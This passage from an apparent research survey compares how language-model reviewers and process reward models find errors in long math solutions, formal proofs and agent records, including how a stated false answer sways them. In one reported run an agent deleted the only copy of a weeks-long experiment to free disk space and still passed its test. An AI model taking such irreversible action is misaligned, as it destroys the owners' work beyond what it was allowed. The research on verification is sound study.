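This mixture can produce a decline that length did not cause. Zheng and colleagues' PRM trained on human labels found the first faulty step in 53.1% of faulty GSM8K solutions and 29.8% of faulty Omni-MATH ones. If its accuracy depended only on the collection a problem came from, it would still find the first faulty step in 44% of faulty solutions with fewer than five steps, but only 36% of those with ten or more. DeltaBench's length curve has the same weakness.

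### More steps to check, or worse checking of each step

Sound solutions can be used to separate compounding from per-step decline. If a PRM passes a fraction *P* of sound solutions with *n* steps, the compounding formula gives a false-alarm rate per step of *f* = 1 − *P*^(1/*n*). The human-label PRM passed 95.3% of sound GSM8K solutions, which average 5.1 steps, so *f* is about 0.9%. It passed 90.1% of sound MATH solutions, which average 6.0 steps, so *f* is about 1.7%. The false-alarm rate per step is nearly twice as high on MATH, although its solutions average less than one step longer.

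The next table extends this to the two Olympiad-level collections, in order of length. The fourth column gives the pass rate that compounding alone would produce if the GSM8K rate applied everywhere.

| Source of problems | Average steps, sound solutions | Passed | Predicted at the GSM8K rate | Implied false-alarm rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.1 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.9% |
| MATH | 6.0 | 90.1% | 94.5% | 1.7% |
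| Omni-MATH | 7.4 | 86.3% | 93.3% | 2.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 8.7 | 87.3% | 92.1% | 1.5% |

The pass rate fell by nine percentage points between GSM8K and Omni-MATH, and compounding accounts for two of them. On OlympiadBench, compounding accounts for about three of the eight points lost.

The PRM was also worse at catching faults on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. False alarms on earlier steps explain only part of its lower localisation, because faulty Omni-MATH solutions average 8.6 steps. Even if every fault came in the last step, a false-alarm rate of 2% per step would stop the PRM too early in only about 14% of them. If the PRM flags sound steps as often in faulty solutions as in sound ones, its catch rate was therefore at most about 35% on Omni-MATH, compared with at least 53% on GSM8K.

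These estimates are rough. The GSM8K rate is based on only nine rejected solutions out of 193, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8% per step. The range for MATH is 1.3% to 2.3%. The two ranges overlap, so chance may explain some of the rise from GSM8K to MATH.

Using average lengths matters less. If half the solutions had four steps and half had twelve, a true rate of 2% per step would come out as 1.96%. A bigger concern is that steps in harder solutions may hold more text, which would raise the rate per step even if the PRM judged each line equally well. Annotators also agreed less often on harder solutions, so some solutions labelled sound may contain errors that the PRM correctly flagged.

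Selection works in the other direction, because only 241 of the 1,000 Omni-MATH solutions are sound, and these are probably for the easier problems. The false-alarm rate on a typical Omni-MATH problem could be higher than 2%.

Omni-MATH and OlympiadBench are the only pair of subsets in ProcessBench where the one with longer sound solutions seems to have easier problems. Sound solutions are longer in OlympiadBench, but Omni-MATH seems harder because experts agreed less often about its solutions and more of its right answers rested on faulty steps. The rate per step should be higher on OlympiadBench if length lowers the quality of each judgement, and higher on Omni-MATH if difficulty does.

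| Reviewer | Omni-MATH (7.4 steps) | OlympiadBench (8.7 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Human-label PRM | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| o1-mini | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 5.1% | 6.7% |

The results split evenly, and the critics' figures are only equivalents because a critic reads the whole solution and gives one verdict. The average lengths of the two collections differ by little more than one step, so this comparison could not settle the question even if all four reviewers agreed.

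More direct evidence suggests that difficulty matters. *Variation in Verification* (2025) sorted problems into four equal groups by difficulty and had models judge whether whole responses were correct. On harder problems the models accepted fewer of the correct responses, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no consistent link with difficulty. One reason is that a model often solves the problem itself and compares answers. In the hard group, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the model's own answer. This kind of false alarm can occur even when the solution is short. When the response is wrong, the same kind of mistake would rarely stop the model from rejecting it, because two wrong answers rarely match.

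### Formal proofs of different lengths

ProofGrid, Arkoudas and Batzoglou's benchmark of formal logic proofs, provides a cleaner test of length. A program checks every line, so the labels do not become less reliable as the proofs grow. The main proof-checking task has 300 proofs, half of them correct. The proofs range from 5 to 125 lines, with a median of 29. Language models wrote 262 of them, and their mistakes are natural. A theorem prover wrote the other 38, and the researchers inserted errors into some of those.

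Each of 24 models had to judge whether a proof was correct and, if not, identify the first error and its type. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 94% of the proofs right, and GPT-4o got 23%. When only the verdict counted, they scored 97% and 51%. Whenever Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the two models best at finding errors, rejected a faulty proof, they identified the right error.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou grouped the proofs by length, with roughly 30 or more in each group. The accuracy of the ten best models declined only gently as proofs grew to about fifty lines, and the best of them stayed above 80% in every group. The accuracy of the other 14 models declined more steeply, but still modestly. The researchers conclude that size is not the main challenge in checking these proofs, and they report a similar result for a harder task with considerably longer proofs.

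The strongest models accepted faulty proofs more often than they rejected sound ones. DeepSeek-V3 did the opposite and rejected 291 of the 300 proofs, while Llama-3.1-405B accepted 84% of them.

A second set has 50 much longer proofs, of 720 to 987 lines each. Of these, 41 are correct and nine have a single inserted error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou ran only the four strongest models on this set. Judged on the verdict alone, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69%, GPT-5.2 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and GPT-5.4 48%. A model that called every proof correct would have scored 82%.

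For at least two models, most mistakes on these long proofs were false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro got about 24 verdicts wrong, and at most nine of those were missed errors, so it rejected at least 15 of the 41 sound proofs. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.4 rejected at least 17 of them.

Compounding would produce this shift towards false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed between 17 and 26 of the sound long proofs, depending on how many of the nine errors it caught. A constant false-alarm rate of 0.05–0.10% per line would give that result at the average length of 839 lines. At the same rate, the model would reject two to five of the 150 sound proofs in the shorter set, where it gave about nine wrong verdicts in total. So the gradual decline in accuracy on short proofs and the steep drop on long ones are both compatible with a reviewer that judges every line equally well.

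The results could also have other explanations. The long proofs contain an average of 215 sub-proofs that rest on temporary assumptions, often nested five or six deep. A reviewer has to track which assumptions hold at each line, so these proofs are harder in structure as well as longer. The set is also small, and each score has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

### Planted faults in longer chains

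*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled test of reviewers. The researchers built synthetic chains from rules of the form "if A, then B", using meaningless symbols in shuffled order. They planted a fault by removing one rule that the chain relied on, which left the step that used the rule, and the steps that depended on that step, without support.

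With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the standard methods got much worse after a few steps, and their Macro-F1 scores fell to 30–40% on chains of up to 50 steps. You et al.'s own method, which checks each step only against earlier steps it has accepted, stayed at 89% or above. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps.

The scoring rule could produce most of this decline, so the result is weaker evidence that length makes reviewers less accurate than it appears. The benchmark counts every step that depends on the fault as unsound, so a reviewer has to flag more steps as the chain grows. In one example from the researchers, a model judging the whole chain rejected the unsupported step but accepted the next one, which followed from it.

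A reviewer that always flagged the first faulty step and nothing else would have a Macro-F1 of 58% if the fault were at step 3 of five, and 37% if it were at step 25 of fifty. The second score is within the range of the standard methods. If only finding the first faulty step counted, the reviewer would score 100% at both lengths. The experiment shows that standard methods handle the consequences of an error badly, but it doesn't show that they miss the error itself more often in longer chains.

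### Following a long chain is not the same as checking one

Models can often carry out long chains of simple logic. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open models a list of rules in which each led to the next, then asked whether the last item followed from the first. They doubled the length from 1 step up to 128 and ran 20 trials at each length. Most models scored at or near 100% at every length. The clearest drops came at 128 steps, where one small reasoning model scored 70% and a larger one scored 85%.

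However, the correct answer in this test was always "True", so a model that always answered "True" would get a perfect score. All seven models tuned for short, direct answers scored 100% at 128 steps, and a later part of the study suggests that a tendency to answer "True" may explain their results. There, the researchers gave the models a five-step chain along with a statement that contradicted one of its middle conclusions, and the expected answer was "Indeterminate". The same seven models scored almost zero and usually answered "True". Reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

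Noticing a contradiction is closer to a reviewer's task than following the rules is, and most models struggled to do it even with only five steps. But the prompt did not tell them to answer "Indeterminate" when statements conflicted, so some may have noticed the conflict and chosen another label. The main chain always had five steps, so the test does not show how detection changes with length.

### Simpson's paradox and the position of an error

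A trend in combined data can reverse when the data are split into groups. This is called Simpson's paradox, and it can affect any comparison between short and long solutions. For example, a reviewer could find a larger share of the faults in long solutions than in short ones on both easy and hard problems, yet a smaller share in long solutions when the two sets of problems are combined.

| Faults found | Short solutions | Long solutions |
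|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 78% | 84% |
| Hard problems | 38% | 44% |
| All problems | 74% | 52% |

In this invented example, 90% of the short solutions answer easy problems, compared with 20% of the long ones. The reviewer does better on long solutions for both easy and hard problems, but looks much worse on them overall.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a related effect in real data. They took reasoning chains in which a model had reached the right answer, planted an error a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after the error, and had the model continue. Their main dataset has 21,238 continuations by Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model, on problems from GSM8K, MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and BIG-Bench Hard (a harder reasoning test).

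The model ended with a wrong answer after 33.5% of the early errors, 27.4% of the middle ones and 22.5% of the late ones. But late errors also leave fewer steps in which to go wrong, and the rate of wrong answers rose from 19.7% with one or two steps left to 41.0% with nine or more. When Jia and Mu compared only cases with three or four steps left, the steady decline from early to late errors disappeared, with rates of 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones.

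The mix of tasks explains most of the high rate for late errors in that comparison. Among late errors with three or four steps left, the model ended with a wrong answer in 38.1% of BIG-Bench Hard cases, 25.9% of MMLU cases and 4.8% of GSM8K cases. Jia and Mu suggest that these cases come from short chains on hard tasks. That doesn't fit the numbers, because a chain with three or four steps left after the three-quarter mark has about 12 to 16 steps. The task mix can still produce the pattern, whichever tasks have the longer chains.

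Difficulty had a much larger effect than position. Moving the error from early to late lowered the overall rate by 11 points. By comparison, the rate rose from 3.9% on GSM8K to 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on questions about global facts. Jia and Mu say their samples are too small to control for position, remaining steps and difficulty at once.

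Their experiment measures whether a model that continues a chain follows the error, not whether a reviewer finds it. A model may reach the right answer without noticing the wrong step. But the warning about mixed tasks also applies to reviewers. If late faults come mostly from long solutions to hard problems, a reviewer may seem to miss them because they are late, when in fact the problems are harder.

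### An experiment that would settle the matter

The experiment suggested earlier, which puts the same fault into short and long versions of one solution, would settle this question. Researchers could start with eight-step solutions that experts have confirmed are sound, half of them for easy problems and half for hard ones. They would plant one fault in each, then lengthen copies to 16, 32, 64 and 128 steps by adding sound steps. Because the problem and the fault stay the same, harder problems could not explain a lower catch rate in the longer versions.

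Existing studies use parts of this design. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) makes fixed edits to finished solutions to test models that judge reasoning, without having a model rewrite the rest. One edit replaces every occurrence of the correct final answer with the same wrong number, which keeps the text consistent. A planted fault must also be consistent with neighbouring steps, or a reviewer could find it by spotting the mismatch.

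The experiment also needs an unaltered sound copy at every length, to measure false alarms. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) uses 929 sound ProcessBench solutions and 929 faulty ones with the same mix of sources. Scoring the two sets separately shows whether a reviewer has become better at spotting errors or only more likely to report them.

Experiments should vary the position of the fault independently of length. Faults tend to come early in ProcessBench but in the middle in *Hard2Verify*, whose solutions come from stronger models. Steps added before the fault give a step-by-step reviewer more chances to raise a false alarm, while steps added after it matter only to reviewers that read the whole solution.

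Reviewers should also judge every step, even after they have flagged one. If a reviewer stops at its first flag, we don't know how it would have judged the later steps. Verdicts on every step would show different patterns depending on the cause.

| Cause of the decline | Adding steps before the fault | Adding steps after the fault | Hard problems compared with easy ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Fewer correct localisations, but the same catch rate on the faulty step | No change in localisation by a step-by-step reviewer | Same result at equal length |
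| Worse judgement in longer text | Lower catch rate on the faulty step | Lower catch rate for critics that read everything | Same result at equal length |
| Difficulty of the problem | No change | No change | Worse result at every length |

More than one pattern could appear at once. For example, length might reduce the catch rate only on hard problems. The experiment would show this because it tests both easy and hard problems at every length.

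The experiment should add both true but irrelevant steps and steps that the conclusion depends on. The irrelevant steps mainly test whether a reviewer can search through a lot of text, while the others also test whether it can follow a long argument. You et al. found that lengthening the path to the conclusion hurt standard methods more than adding irrelevant branches did. Writing the steps in a formal language like ProofGrid's would let a program confirm that each one was sound, though the results might not carry over to ordinary mathematical prose.

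The experiment would need more long solutions than ProcessBench contains. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers would need about 290 different faulty solutions at each length. Using the same faults at every length would reduce that number, because each solution would serve as its own comparison. Human reviewers could take the same test, but each person should see only one version of a problem, since someone who found the fault in the short version would know where to look in the long one.

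## Does judging one step at a time prevent the decline?

Judging one step at a time slows the decline in some tests but does not prevent it. Critics that read ProcessBench solutions one paragraph at a time found more errors than critics that read them whole, but they still did worse on the harder and longer solutions. On the physics solutions, step-by-step reviewers did worse than reviewers that read everything. How well step-by-step judging works depends largely on how often a reviewer wrongly flags a correct step, and on whether an error is visible without reading later steps.

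### The arguments for and against

A critic that checks one step at a time gets a small question about each step and has to answer every one, whereas a critic that reads a forty-step solution at once has to keep track of all of it and can skim. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, prove that when a proof consists of short blocks that each depend on few others, each check needs the same amount of text however long the proof is.

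One drawback of stepwise review is that every extra verdict is another chance of a false alarm, as the compounding formula describes. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), models were considerably less accurate on solutions without mistakes when they gave a reasoned verdict on each step instead of one verdict on the whole solution. The researchers suspected that the number of verdicts was the cause.

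The other drawback is that the reviewer cannot see later steps. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* gives a formal version of this objection. Two solutions can look equally sound when each step is checked only against earlier ones, and differ only in whether some step supports the next. No rule based on those checks alone can tell them apart. In the cosine example, a stepwise reviewer would have to judge the faulty paragraph without the clue in the last line.

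### Whole solutions against single paragraphs

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, tested six models on three of the four ProcessBench collections. Their stepwise critic is given the problem, the paragraphs it has accepted and the current paragraph, and it stops at the first paragraph it judges incorrect. They compared it with ProcessBench's published scores for the same models reading whole solutions. The table shows averages over the six models, and each pair lists accuracy on faulty solutions, then on sound ones.

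| Source of problems | Whole solution | One paragraph at a time | F1, whole | F1, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50 / 90 | 61 / 93 | 64 | 74 |
| MATH | 39 / 85 | 59 / 85 | 53 | 69 |
| OlympiadBench | 32 / 77 | 49 / 76 | 44 | 58 |

Stepwise review found more errors than whole-solution review in every collection, with almost no increase in false alarms on average. But its F1 fell by 21% from GSM8K to OlympiadBench, compared with 31% for whole-solution review. The gain from stepwise review was also no larger on OlympiadBench than on MATH, although OlympiadBench solutions are longer.

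Some of the gain could come from making more calls to the model. In a rough comparison on OlympiadBench, voting over eight readings of the whole solution raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's F1 only from 48.9 to 54.6, while reading one paragraph at a time, which takes about nine calls for a typical solution, raised it to 62.2. On GSM8K, stepwise review with a smaller Qwen model cost 3.6 times as much as a single reading.

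Fang and colleagues also built a test in which the length of the solution changes but the steps hardly do. A solution starts with a row of four-digit numbers, adds each neighbouring pair to make a shorter row, and repeats until one number is left. This takes one addition with two starting numbers and 28 with eight. Half of the solutions contain one wrong digit. The stepwise critic sees only one addition at a time, so the length of the solution cannot affect how it judges each one.

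When Qwen2.5-72B read whole solutions, its F1 fell from 99.6 with one addition to 49.5 with 28, but when it checked one addition at a time, its F1 stayed at 98. Critics that read the whole solution wrote as though they were checking every equation, but Fang and colleagues concluded that they were not really checking them.

Weaker models' scores still fell with length when they checked one addition at a time. Qwen2.5-7B scored 97, 90, 85 and 71 on solutions with 1, 6, 15 and 28 additions. A constant false-alarm rate of 1.5% per addition and a catch rate of 97% would give 98, 92, 83 and 72, so compounding errors alone can account for its decline. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* ran the same test with Llama-3.3-70B, and the score for stepwise review fell from 99 to 47. A false-alarm rate of about 3% would be enough to cause that drop.

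### What the reviewer sees with each step

An addition can be checked without any context, but a step in ordinary mathematics usually relies on earlier ones. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compares a reviewer given all the earlier steps with one given only those that a model has picked out as needed for the current step.

Seeing only the needed steps helped reviewers find errors but made them reject more sound steps. On MATH solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o classified 70% of steps correctly with this shorter input, up from 51%. On solutions with right answers, its accuracy fell from 99% to 92%. If the false alarms were independent, that drop would cut GPT-4o's chance of passing a sound ten-step solution from 87% to 43%. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, fell much further, from 92% to 65%, on grade-school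 solutions with right answers.

Hiding the later steps matters more when a wrong step sounds reasonable. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* includes a test on 450 medical solutions, half with planted errors, where a mistaken diagnosis can be followed by statements that are each medically plausible. Llama-3.3-70B located 11.6% of the errors when it read whole solutions and 12.4% when it read forwards one block at a time. The researchers' method, which also checks whether each block gives a valid basis for the next and then compares several candidate steps before choosing, located 27.1%.

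That method has several parts, so looking ahead does not explain the whole gain. Without the check against the next block, its accuracy at locating errors in grade-school solutions fell from 68% to 59%. Without the final comparison of candidates, it fell to 45%.

### The physics study

Yeadon and colleagues ran the comparison on harder material, with errors that models had made unprompted. They took text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very difficult questions, and kept those that had exact answers and needed several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted the 79 remaining questions. By the final labels, 130 of the 237 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained a false step.

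Eight models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written a third of the solutions, then reviewed them. The table shows their results when they read each solution in full without seeing the correct answer. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two preceding columns, so a reviewer that guesses scores 0.5.

| Reviewer | Faulty solutions flagged | Sound solutions passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
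| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97% | 8% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 38% | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 34% | 74% | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 54% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 84% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 90% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% | 0.844 |

In the stepwise version, the reviewer saw the problem and the solution up to the current step, and judged only that step. If it flagged any step, the whole solution counted as flagged, and the earliest flagged step marked the location of the error. Average balanced accuracy was 0.614, compared with 0.637 when the reviewer judged whole solutions at once, and exact localisation was 0.196, compared with 0.261.

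Stepwise review has slightly lower balanced accuracy than whole-solution review, but its score of 0.614 is within the 95% confidence interval for the whole-solution score (0.605 to 0.666). The evidence that stepwise review is worse at naming the faulty step is stronger, because its localisation score of 0.196 is below the whole-solution interval of 0.212 to 0.312.

The weaker reviewers raised most of the false alarms. Specificity, the share of sound solutions a reviewer passes, ranged from 0.178 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.967 for Fable 5. If the sound solutions had about ten steps each, those figures imply false-alarm rates of roughly 16% and 0.3% per step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged most of the sound solutions and named the right step in only 28% of the faulty ones, so it was not accurate enough to decide when to interrupt a model at work.

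However, extra false alarms do not explain why stepwise review did worse. Both of those reviewers passed slightly more sound solutions when judging one step at a time than when reading whole solutions. Based on the averages, the eight reviewers together passed about 65% of sound solutions either way. They did worse on the faulty solutions, missing 42% of them instead of 38%. When they did flag a faulty solution, they named the right step about 34% of the time, down from 42%.

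Yeadon and colleagues warn that their stepwise test changed several things at once. It hid the later steps, split the solution into parts, and asked for a verdict on every step, which took many more calls. They see the result as evidence that checking a solution while a model is still writing it can be much harder than checking a finished one, but not as a measure of how much harder.

### How much reviewers lean on the answer

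A reviewer that reads a whole solution can use the conclusion as a clue. To measure how much this helps, Yeadon and colleagues also gave reviewers the correct answer, told them it was correct, and warned them that a right answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796.

Nearly all of the gain in finding errors came from solutions with wrong answers, where reviewers flagged 29.9 percentage points more. When the answer was right but the solution contained an error, they flagged 8.3 points fewer, with a confidence interval from 19.6 fewer to 3.0 more, so there is no evidence of improvement. A rule that only checks whether the final answer is correct would score 0.888, above the reviewers' average.

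The researchers then presented seven reviewers with 82 faulty solutions, leaving the reasoning unchanged but giving each solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The reviewers' flagging rate was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they had none. The rate fell for stronger reviewers too. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions when given no answer, but 19% when given the wrong one.

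Seeing a false answer even led reviewers to accept solutions whose errors they had already found. In 177 cases, a reviewer had correctly identified the faulty step without seeing any answer. When shown the false answer that matched the solution, it accepted the solution in 98 of those cases, compared with two when shown the true answer.

A false answer could also lead the reviewer to report errors in sound reasoning. When the researchers took 50 sound solutions and presented a wrong answer from another model as correct, the share flagged as faulty rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the reviewer blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning.

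Reviewers' reliance on the conclusion may explain part of the accuracy lost in stepwise review, since a reviewer that sees one step at a time can't consult the conclusion until the end. Accuracy was lowest when reviewers saw no conclusion, higher when they saw the solution's own conclusion, and highest when they saw a trusted answer. Relying on the conclusion is a weakness when an argument is wrong but its conclusion looks right. In that case, a stepwise reviewer loses less by not seeing the ending, and nothing later in the solution can make a faulty step seem correct.

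### Rewriting a proof into blocks

Most proofs do not divide neatly, because a sentence may depend on a definition or assumption from several pages earlier. Barkallah and colleagues therefore have a model rewrite the proof before anyone checks it. Each block of the rewritten proof states what it assumes, what it concludes and how it gets there. Their method has four stages:

1. A model rewrites the proof into blocks. It then compares them with the original, to make sure that the rewriting has not repaired a mistake or added one.
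2. The model checks each block in a separate call, treating the blocks it relies on as correct.
3. Another call reads the original proof along with all the reported errors, throws out false alarms, and matches the rest to the original steps.
4. The whole process runs several times, and an error counts if any run reports it.

In one Olympiad proof, an earlier result was that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as though every nonzero number in the set had the same sign. The block for that lemma placed the earlier result next to the step that used it, so the checker could detect the mismatch.

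On the 200 Hard2Verify solutions, with GPT-5.4 mini used throughout, eight runs of the block method found about 90% of the faulty steps. Eight ordinary whole-solution reviews found about as many, but the block method flagged 28% fewer sound steps as faulty per solution.

Splitting alone did not produce this advantage. Barkallah and colleagues also tried checking each original step in its own call, with the whole solution in view, which takes about as many calls as checking blocks. This method gave fewer false alarms but missed so many errors that it needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many as one ordinary review. Showing the model only the step and the problem worked even worse.

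Without its third stage, which filters the reported errors, the block method did worse than ordinary review. That stage is a model call that reads the whole solution, so even this method's advantage depends on more than judging blocks separately.

The gain looked larger on research mathematics. Barkallah and colleagues collected preprints whose authors later corrected an error, and asked models to locate the error in the uncorrected version. They describe the set as 100 papers with 109 known errors, although their account of the filtering ends with 35 papers. After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors, but the block method found more of them and raised fewer alarms that matched no known error. Some of those alarms may have been correct, because the labels include only errors that the preprints' authors disclosed. On a subset of 35 papers, the block method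 also did better with both a smaller and a larger version of GPT-5.4.

A third test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. Mathematicians had refereed the proofs, which contain 24 errors. With GPT-5.5, one run of the block method found 66% of the errors and ordinary review found 54%, a difference of about three errors. With both methods, about three-quarters of the reported errors were real.

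The block method found no more errors than ordinary review in nine-step solutions but found more in whole papers, so its advantage may grow with length. However, the papers are also harder and their labels less complete, which could explain the difference. On Hard2Verify, blocks stayed about the same size as proofs grew, so length alone should not make each check harder. Longer proofs still need more checks, which raises the chances of a false alarm and leaves more for the filtering stage to remove.

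### Which reviewers gain from it

Judging one step at a time tends to help reviewers that are too lenient or too strict when they read whole solutions. Qwen2.5-32B was too lenient on whole OlympiadBench solutions, passing 90% of the sound ones but locating only 22% of the errors. When it read one paragraph at a time, it passed 80% of the sound solutions and located 55% of the errors. Qwen2.5-7B was too strict, passing only 46% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions when it read them whole. Stepwise review raised that to 75%, and the model also located slightly more errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also passed more of the sound physics solutions under stepwise review, but still fewer than one in five.

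Whether closer reading produces useful error reports depends on how capable the reviewing model is. In *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025) had models read a whole proof, then concentrate on each half, then on each quarter, and reject the proof as soon as any reading found an error. On 1,000 graded Olympiad proofs, this raised the share of faulty proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of correct proofs it passed from 92% to 85%.

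They then examined a sample of the rejected proofs that the benchmark had labelled correct. Of ten rejected by Gemini 3 Pro, eight contained a serious error that the human graders had missed. Of 20 rejected by GPT-5, nine had a serious error and nine had a small one. Qwen3-30B's objections were unfounded in 18 of 20 cases. Many of a strong reviewer's apparent false alarms are therefore correct, so benchmark scores understate the benefit of closer reading.

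The gap between strong and weak reviewers grows with length. Zhang and colleagues compiled failure logs from teams of AI agents and found that stepwise review identified the decisive step more often than reading a whole log at once. However, the accuracy of stepwise review also fell most steeply as logs grew, and every method's accuracy was close to zero on the longest logs.

Stepwise review is therefore most likely to help a strong reviewer that rarely rejects a sound step, particularly if it can see the rest of the solution and a further check filters its objections. A weak reviewer may benefit on solutions of five or ten steps but lose that benefit on longer ones as false alarms build up. The physics study suggests that any reviewer does worse when it has to judge each step before the next one is written.

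## What happens in agent records of dozens or hundreds of steps?

Reviewers locate errors far less often in long agent records than in short ones. In coding records averaging 120 steps, leading language models found the critical error only 7–17% of the time, and methods designed for long records find it about a quarter of the time. But long records also come from different tasks than short ones, and models did better on one set of 29-step records than on a set of nine-step ones.

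### How an agent record differs from a solution

A step in an agent record usually combines a thought, an action such as running a search or editing a file, and the action's result, whereas a step in a mathematical solution is a statement that a reviewer can check against the problem and earlier steps. Evidence that an agent's step is faulty may be in a rule at the start of the instructions, a price that appeared forty steps earlier, or a web page that the agent only skimmed.

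A failed action is also not always a mistake. An agent often has to try a tool to find out how it behaves, so Fan and colleagues let annotators mark a step as neutral, for example when a valid web address returns an error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for an error. The step must commit the agent to something instead of only gathering information, it must be wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it must lead away from any path that could still solve the task.

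Agents can also do damage that no later step can undo. In one run from that study, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost, but the run still passed its test.

### What makes an error critical

The critical error, unlike the first faulty step, must have caused the agent to fail its task. Most later work takes its exact definition from Zhang and colleagues, who compiled the Who&When collection of failure logs. They call a mistaken action at step *t* of a failed record decisive if the task would succeed with that action replaced by a correct one, the later steps adjusted to be correct too, and everything before *t* unchanged. The critical error is the earliest decisive mistake.

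Read literally, this definition is too broad. If every later step also becomes correct, fixing almost any mistake leads to success, even a harmless one, so the critical error would nearly always be the first mistake. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, instead imagine re-running the same agents from the corrected step. That avoids the problem, but the agents might fail for a new reason, and the step identified as critical could change between re-runs.

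In practice, annotators judge from the record without re-running anything. Qi and colleagues told their annotators to look for a mistake that the record clearly contradicts, that caused the failure, and that the agent did not later correct. If several mistakes qualified, the annotators chose the earliest.

One customer-service record shows how far apart the first faulty step and the critical error can be. A customer wanted to change two flights and upgrade to business class within a $200 budget. The airline required every flight in a booking to have the same cabin class.

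| Step | What the agent did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Searched for flights without the customer's preferred hours | Nothing, because the next turn still produced a suitable flight |
| 15 | Said that travel insurance waives change fees, which is false | Nothing, because the agent later corrected the mistake |
| 25 | Offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, for an extra $152 | The policy made this plan impossible |
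| 27 | Tried to book the upgrade | The system charged both flights as business class, $725 in all, and the payment failed |
| 33–43 | Tried other ways to pay | Every attempt failed, and the agent passed the customer to a human |

The critical error is at step 25. A reviewer looking for the first faulty step would pick step 9, and one looking for the point where the run visibly broke down would pick step 27.

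Only failed runs have critical errors. The agent that deleted the experiment passed its test, so its run contains a serious mistake but no critical error. A reviewer that searches failed runs for critical errors would never examine it.

### Most errors in a failed run are not the critical one

In the 50 failed records that three students marked for Qi and colleagues, all three marked the same 381 of the 1,373 steps as faulty, or 7.6 per record. Only one faulty step in each record was critical. The agents later repaired 62% of the other 331. Another 31% persisted to the end of the run, and 7% were never repaired but had no effect. For example, one agent counted four search results as two, but nothing it did afterwards depended on the number.

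These figures show why critical errors are hard to locate even for a reviewer that judges steps well. A reviewer that recognised every faulty step but guessed at random which one caused the failure would be right about 13% of the time. If it could also rule out the repaired and harmless errors, about three candidates per record would remain, and a random guess would be right about a third of the time.

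Longer records contained more faulty steps, so the reviewer has more real errors to choose between when looking for the critical one. Its accuracy on critical errors can therefore fall with length even if it judges every individual step correctly. The compounding formula does not cover this decline because it counts only the reviewer's mistakes about individual steps.

Rahman and colleagues studied recovery in both successful and failed runs, using 2,518 agent records from software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. After its first mistake, an agent solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be faulty if the step before it was faulty. The 30.5% is consistent with the 62% of errors repaired in the smaller sample, because an agent can repair five errors and still fail because of a sixth.

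Whether an agent recovered from a mistake depended largely on feedback from its environment. Software agents seldom noticed their own mistakes, but this feedback often led them to recover. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but got less feedback, so they tended to stay stuck.

### Locating the first error in short records

In AgentProcessBench, a benchmark from Fan and colleagues, models label every step of an agent record. Its 1,000 records come from five models attempting each of 200 tasks, which include multi-hop questions, web research, function calls and customer service. The records contain 8,509 labelled steps, an average of 8.5 each, and only about 11% of records have 16 or more steps.

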